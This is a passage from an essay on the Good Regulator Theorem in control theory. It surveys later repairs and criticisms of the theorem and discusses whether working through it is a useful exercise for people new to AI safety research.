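The guarantee is weak for most players in this game, but it improves if one watches the same player in different conditions. For example, if the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four bits always guesses correctly. Entropy then falls from 4 bits to 0, and the theorem guarantees that the player uses at least 3 bits of information. The converse does not hold, since a player who sees all five bits and enters the exact opposite uses 5 bits of information and achieves nothing.

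The theorem deals sensibly with the regulator that always played r4 in the three-state example. That regulator was blind, so its success counts towards B and is not evidence of a model. But B can also be too large. In 2026 another fellow gave the example of someone who has to go out dressed for the weather when the chance of rain is 50%. Staying at home every day makes the outcome certain, so B is 1 bit, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that even a person who dresses correctly 99% of the time has any information about the weather. The fellow proved a version that measures how close the outcomes come to a chosen goal, so that staying at home no longer counts as success. The fellow acknowledged that the proofs relied heavily on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

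### Models that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem differently, by changing what it means to have a model. Their agent and environment affect each other at every step, and an observer chooses which joint states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. For each state of the agent, the observer can then list the environment states paired with it in this set, and interpret the agent as believing that the environment is in one of them.

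For example, suppose a thermostat switches a heater on at 20°C or below, switches it off at 24°C or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. If the temperature starts between 20°C and 23°C with the heater on, or between 21°C and 24°C with it off, it always stays within the range for the heater's current state. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the temperature is between 20°C and 23°C whenever the heater is on. One step later, the temperature must be between 21°C and 24°C. If the sensor then reads at least 24°C, the heater goes off and the new belief is "between 21°C and 24°C". The evidence shows that the temperature is exactly 24°C, but the vaguer belief is still true, and the definition permits an agent to forget.

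Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always update consistently if and only if the pair stays in the safe set. The result covers every good regulator, including the complicated ones that Conant and Ashby excluded, and it applies when an agent can sense the results of its own actions. The tradeoff is that the model depends partly on the observer, because choosing different good states or a different safe set gives the same agent different beliefs.

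Some of these models are also trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that the world is somewhere in the safe set never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. The theorem covers both, so Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must begin by building a model. Wentworth's third result is narrower but distinguishes them, because a doorstop has one task and needs no memory, while a detective who doesn't yet know which question will matter has to keep track of the evidence.

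## Objections to the theorem as material for training

Repairing a theorem is worthwhile only if it contains something worth keeping, and several readers of this one think it contains very little. Richard Kennaway, Jonas Moss and Thobani object to the theorem itself or to what people infer from it. None of them asks whether a trainee should spend time on it, but their objections bear on that question because someone could learn a theorem thoroughly and come away with the wrong picture of what agents do.

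### Regulators that cannot see S

In the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Kennaway pointed out that a thermostat senses Z, not S. He concluded that the theorem excludes every controller that senses the variable it controls, which in his view means every control system.

Other readers looked for exceptions, such as a dishwasher that runs a fixed programme without checking the plates, or a robot that can work out its position from the turning of its wheels without ever measuring it. Others replied that a machine like the dishwasher needs a person to inspect the results and adjust it, and that the robot controls only its estimate, which may drift away from its real position.

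Kennaway also rejected Harwood's suggestion of chaining time steps together. He said that a room thermostat has no time step, and that in more complicated systems the causal relationships may change with the chosen step. He added that the resulting diagram never ends, so anyone reasoning about it has to use the fact that it repeats, which brings back the loop. Another reader pointed out that a heater takes a minute or more to affect the sensor, and that sampling a signal often enough loses no information. That reader seems to be right about time steps, and Kennaway himself noted that modern autopilots sample their sensors many times a second. But Kennaway's main point, that a thermostat never senses S, doesn't depend on how one divides time.

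Conant and Ashby knew about this kind of regulation and called it "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because a regulator that waits for an error can never reduce the entropy of Z to zero. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. But in a stream of icy air, nerves in the cow's skin sense the cold directly, and the temperature in its brain rises without first falling. After that, they mainly considered regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance.

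A simple calculation shows that this is partly right but leaves something out. Suppose the weather changes a room's temperature by −1, 0 or +1 degree at each step, with equal probability. A regulator that senses the weather can cancel each change as it happens, so the temperature stays constant and the entropy H(Z) is 0. A regulator that senses only the room can undo each change one step later, so the room is always off by the latest change and H(Z) is 1.585 bits.

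Suppose that people coming and going also move the temperature up or down by one degree at random at each step, and that the first regulator can't sense them. Its errors accumulate to a root-mean-square of 10 degrees after 100 steps. The second regulator undoes these changes too and is never off by more than 2 degrees. Real rooms have disturbances like these. Kennaway said that a controller without a thermometer would need information about how well the walls conduct heat, how many people and pets are in the room and how warm the neighbouring rooms are, and that its designer would need a thermometer to calibrate it anyway.

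After their proof, Conant and Ashby claimed that the theorem applies equally well to error-controlled regulation. In the arrangement they had in mind, information about the disturbance reaches the regulator only through S. R being a function of S then means only that the regulator responds to its input without randomness. This is presumably why Wentworth remarked, in the comments on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, that the theorem's content is trivial for feedback control.

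When a critic asked for a practical example of a system the theorem describes, Harwood replied that the theorem was "a toy model" and that he didn't think any example would meet all of the critic's conditions. He was studying it for what he might learn about agents, and was sure it was useless for most practical control problems. The critic answered that an agent with a goal has to use whatever means will achieve it, that this is practically the definition of a control system, and that Harwood was therefore interested in better control systems, such as thermostats, whether he realised it or not.

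I would not call this a refutation of the theorem. Its proof is sound for the set-up it describes, and some regulators do sense causes, as the cow's skin shows. But the title makes a claim about every good regulator, and the proof does not cover most of the familiar ones.

### Low entropy and success

A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage whatever the regulator does. Suppose cleaning works on 80% of days. The outcomes then have an entropy of 0.72 bits if the regulator cleans every day, and zero if it does nothing, because there is garbage every day. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the idle regulator is the good one because its outcomes have lower entropy.

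Another commenter defended the definition by saying that "good" here means good at keeping outcomes regular, and that Conant and Ashby had said so openly. Thobani credits a reviewer with a more interesting defence, that Conant and Ashby may have believed that keeping outcomes within a narrow range is the hard part and that where the range lies is more a matter of choice. This defence is reasonable for a thermostat, because its owner can choose the temperature. It fails for the city, where no policy produces clean streets every day and the only perfectly predictable outcome is the bad one.

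Harwood argued that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, even if it isn't enough. A thermostat that left a room equally likely to be at any temperature between −25°C and 75°C would be useless, even though the average would be 25°C. His critic replied that a thermostat could hold a room just as steadily at 40°C.

Wentworth offered a different defence, which turns a problem about utility into one about entropy. It shifts all the utilities so that they are negative, then has each outcome trigger a number of fair coin flips equal to the absolute value of its utility, with a biased coin for any fraction. Worse outcomes produce more flips and therefore more entropy, so a regulator that minimises the entropy of the flips should also maximise expected utility.

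A reader who worked through the algebra found a missing term. Suppose one policy always gives a utility of −3, while another gives −1 or −4 with equal probability. The second has the higher expected utility, at −2.5, but its coin flips have an entropy of 3.5 bits, with 2.5 from the coins and 1 from the uncertainty about how many coins there will be. The first policy's flips have only 3 bits, so minimising entropy selects the wrong policy.

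The reader's correction amounts to removing log₂ (1/P(z)) flips from each outcome z. In the example, the second policy then needs no flips after the better outcome and three after the worse one. Its total entropy falls to 2.5 bits, so it correctly beats the first. But the number of flips now depends on how often the regulator produces each outcome, which the reader found "a bit weird". A rare outcome can also need a negative number of flips. One with a utility of −1 and a probability of 1/4 would need −1 flips, so all the utilities would have to be shifted down further.

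It is easier to express entropy minimisation as expected utility maximisation than the reverse. The two are the same if the utility of each outcome z is log₂ P(z). Outcomes then have higher utility the more probable they are, which is why the city full of garbage does so well.

The commenter who invented the city accepted that Wentworth's approach might work without the assumptions that the regulator sees everything and that S and R determine the outcome. Wentworth agreed that the 1970 proof fails under his construction. The proof's lemma requires Z to be a function of S, and no regulator can make a fair coin predictable. Wentworth had already proved a version of the theorem for expected utility, so anyone who wants a result about success can use that version and ignore the problem with coins.

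### Is the theorem trivial?

Moss argued in 2022 that the theorem is true but uninteresting, and that the conclusion about models is false. In Moss's version, each state of the world has a set of good actions. This set depends only on the state, so a rule for choosing from it need not depend on anything else, and that is all the theorem asserts. The rule need not even use information about the state. For example, a regulator that always takes the same action uses none. Moss also objected that Conant and Ashby use the word "isomorphic" so loosely that a constant counts as isomorphic to everything.

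Moss is right about models and about the word, but part of the theorem Moss calls trivial is not. When the criterion is entropy, the good actions at a state can't be determined from that state alone, because whether z2 is a good result there depends on which outcomes the regulator produces at the other states. The lemma deals with this dependence. Moss called the proof a mess and admitted not having bothered to look at it.

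The same post wrongly claims that the theorem holds for every optimal rule and not only the simplest. In the three-state example, r2 and r3 both lead to z1 at s2. A regulator that can also sense the wind could play r2 at s2 when the wind is from the west and r3 when it is from the east. It can still get z1 every time, but its action is not a function of S. Conant and Ashby needed their simplicity condition to exclude such a regulator.

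A reader of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* had a similar reaction to the theorem's statement: "Really! This is the theorem?" The reader asked for confirmation, then accepted the statement because Wentworth's post gave the same one. Harwood replied with the original wording and agreed that the theorem had nothing to do with modelling and was "not very interesting". He said he had explained it because the paper and the discussions around it had surrounded a simple theorem with so much mysticism that people often couldn't tell what it was.

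That is a good reason, given how people use the theorem. One reader of Wentworth's post recalled that Frith and Metzinger had cited it when writing about self-punishment. They argued that a person who wants to avoid punishment by society is trying to regulate society's behaviour, and so must internalise a model of society's preferences. The reader thought some form of the argument was still plausible without the theorem. Crutchfield takes a kinder view of the 1970 paper as history, introducing it in a collection of foundational papers and presenting today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of Wiener's cybernetics.

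In a 2024 paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, Thobani extends the charge of triviality to the Internal Model Principle. Under the version he examines, a controller contains a model if its states correspond one-to-one with those of its environment and follow a rule of their own. This condition is stricter than the Good Regulator Theorem's because it excludes a controller that never changes in a changing environment, but Thobani argues that it is still far too loose.

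His first counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over ground that gradually levels out. The spring's length and change in length correspond one-to-one with the ground's height and change in height, so the spring meets the definition. Yet nothing uses the spring to predict the ground, and nobody could run it ahead of the bicycle to find out what is coming, because it holds information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it.

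One might therefore require that the environment no longer affects the controller. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock stays where it lands, and its radioactivity serves as a clock. A high wave corresponds to a rock on the beach at an even-numbered time or on the seabed at an odd-numbered time. Grouped this way, the rock's states match the waves exactly, although only the first wave touches it.

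Thobani argues that a person could not generally use such a rock to predict the waves, because identifying the groups might require an infinitely long list of clock states. His own example is easier, since anyone who could read the clock would only have to check whether the number was even. But the rock itself still does nothing with the match, which is what his argument requires.

Thobani thinks a model should make predictions about its target that an agent can use to succeed at something, and that the theorem does not require this. Some cognitive scientists reject this requirement because they hold that an organism's model consists in its activity and involves no representations. Thobani replies that they then need some other way to exclude the rock. Wentworth's version of the theorem comes closer to what Thobani wants, because its regulator stores information about S in memory and later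 acts on it.

### What the objections imply for a trainee

The case against the exercise has to draw on criticisms that people made for other reasons, and Kennaway's is the most useful. If most agents act on feedback, a newcomer who spends weeks on a regulator that sees S and acts once is studying an unusual case. Harwood's own thermostat example shows that the danger is real, since it contains a mistake that a few days with a control theory textbook would probably have prevented.

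Wentworth's choices also lend some support to the view that newcomers should begin with open problems or experiments. A reader urged him to turn his repaired theorem into a paper about neural networks and suggested getting a grant to hire a co-author. Wentworth declined, describing the repair as a side project and his other research as "much more promising". He wanted to know when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of the system and not just its behaviour. He was talking about his own time, not a trainee's, and he offered to help anyone else who wanted to write the paper. He also thought applying the theorem to neural networks would take real technical work, because someone would have to decide which part of each network counts as the regulator, the system and so on.

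On the other hand, many of the theorem's faults are at the right level for a beginner. One example is enough to show that entropy ignores whether an outcome is good, and Scholten's primer, written for roughly high-school readers, provides it. Finding the missing term in Wentworth's construction takes some algebra with the definition of entropy. A difficult modern theorem with no known faults offers fewer chances to catch an experienced researcher in a mistake.

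Thobani's objection is harder to turn into an exercise. Re-proving the theorem shows how little "model" means in it, but doesn't help much to decide what the word should mean. Thobani leaves that largely to future work and hopes someone will prove a new principle for models that an agent actually uses. A trainee could take this up as a research question, but not one to settle in ten weeks.

The misleading title is also most useful to a learner who doesn't yet know it is misleading. Wentworth, Moss, Harwood and Thobani have published criticisms of the theorem, so a newcomer who looks it up is likely to read about its faults before its proof. The remaining exercise is to check the critics' arguments, and Moss's claim about every optimal rule would be a good place to start.
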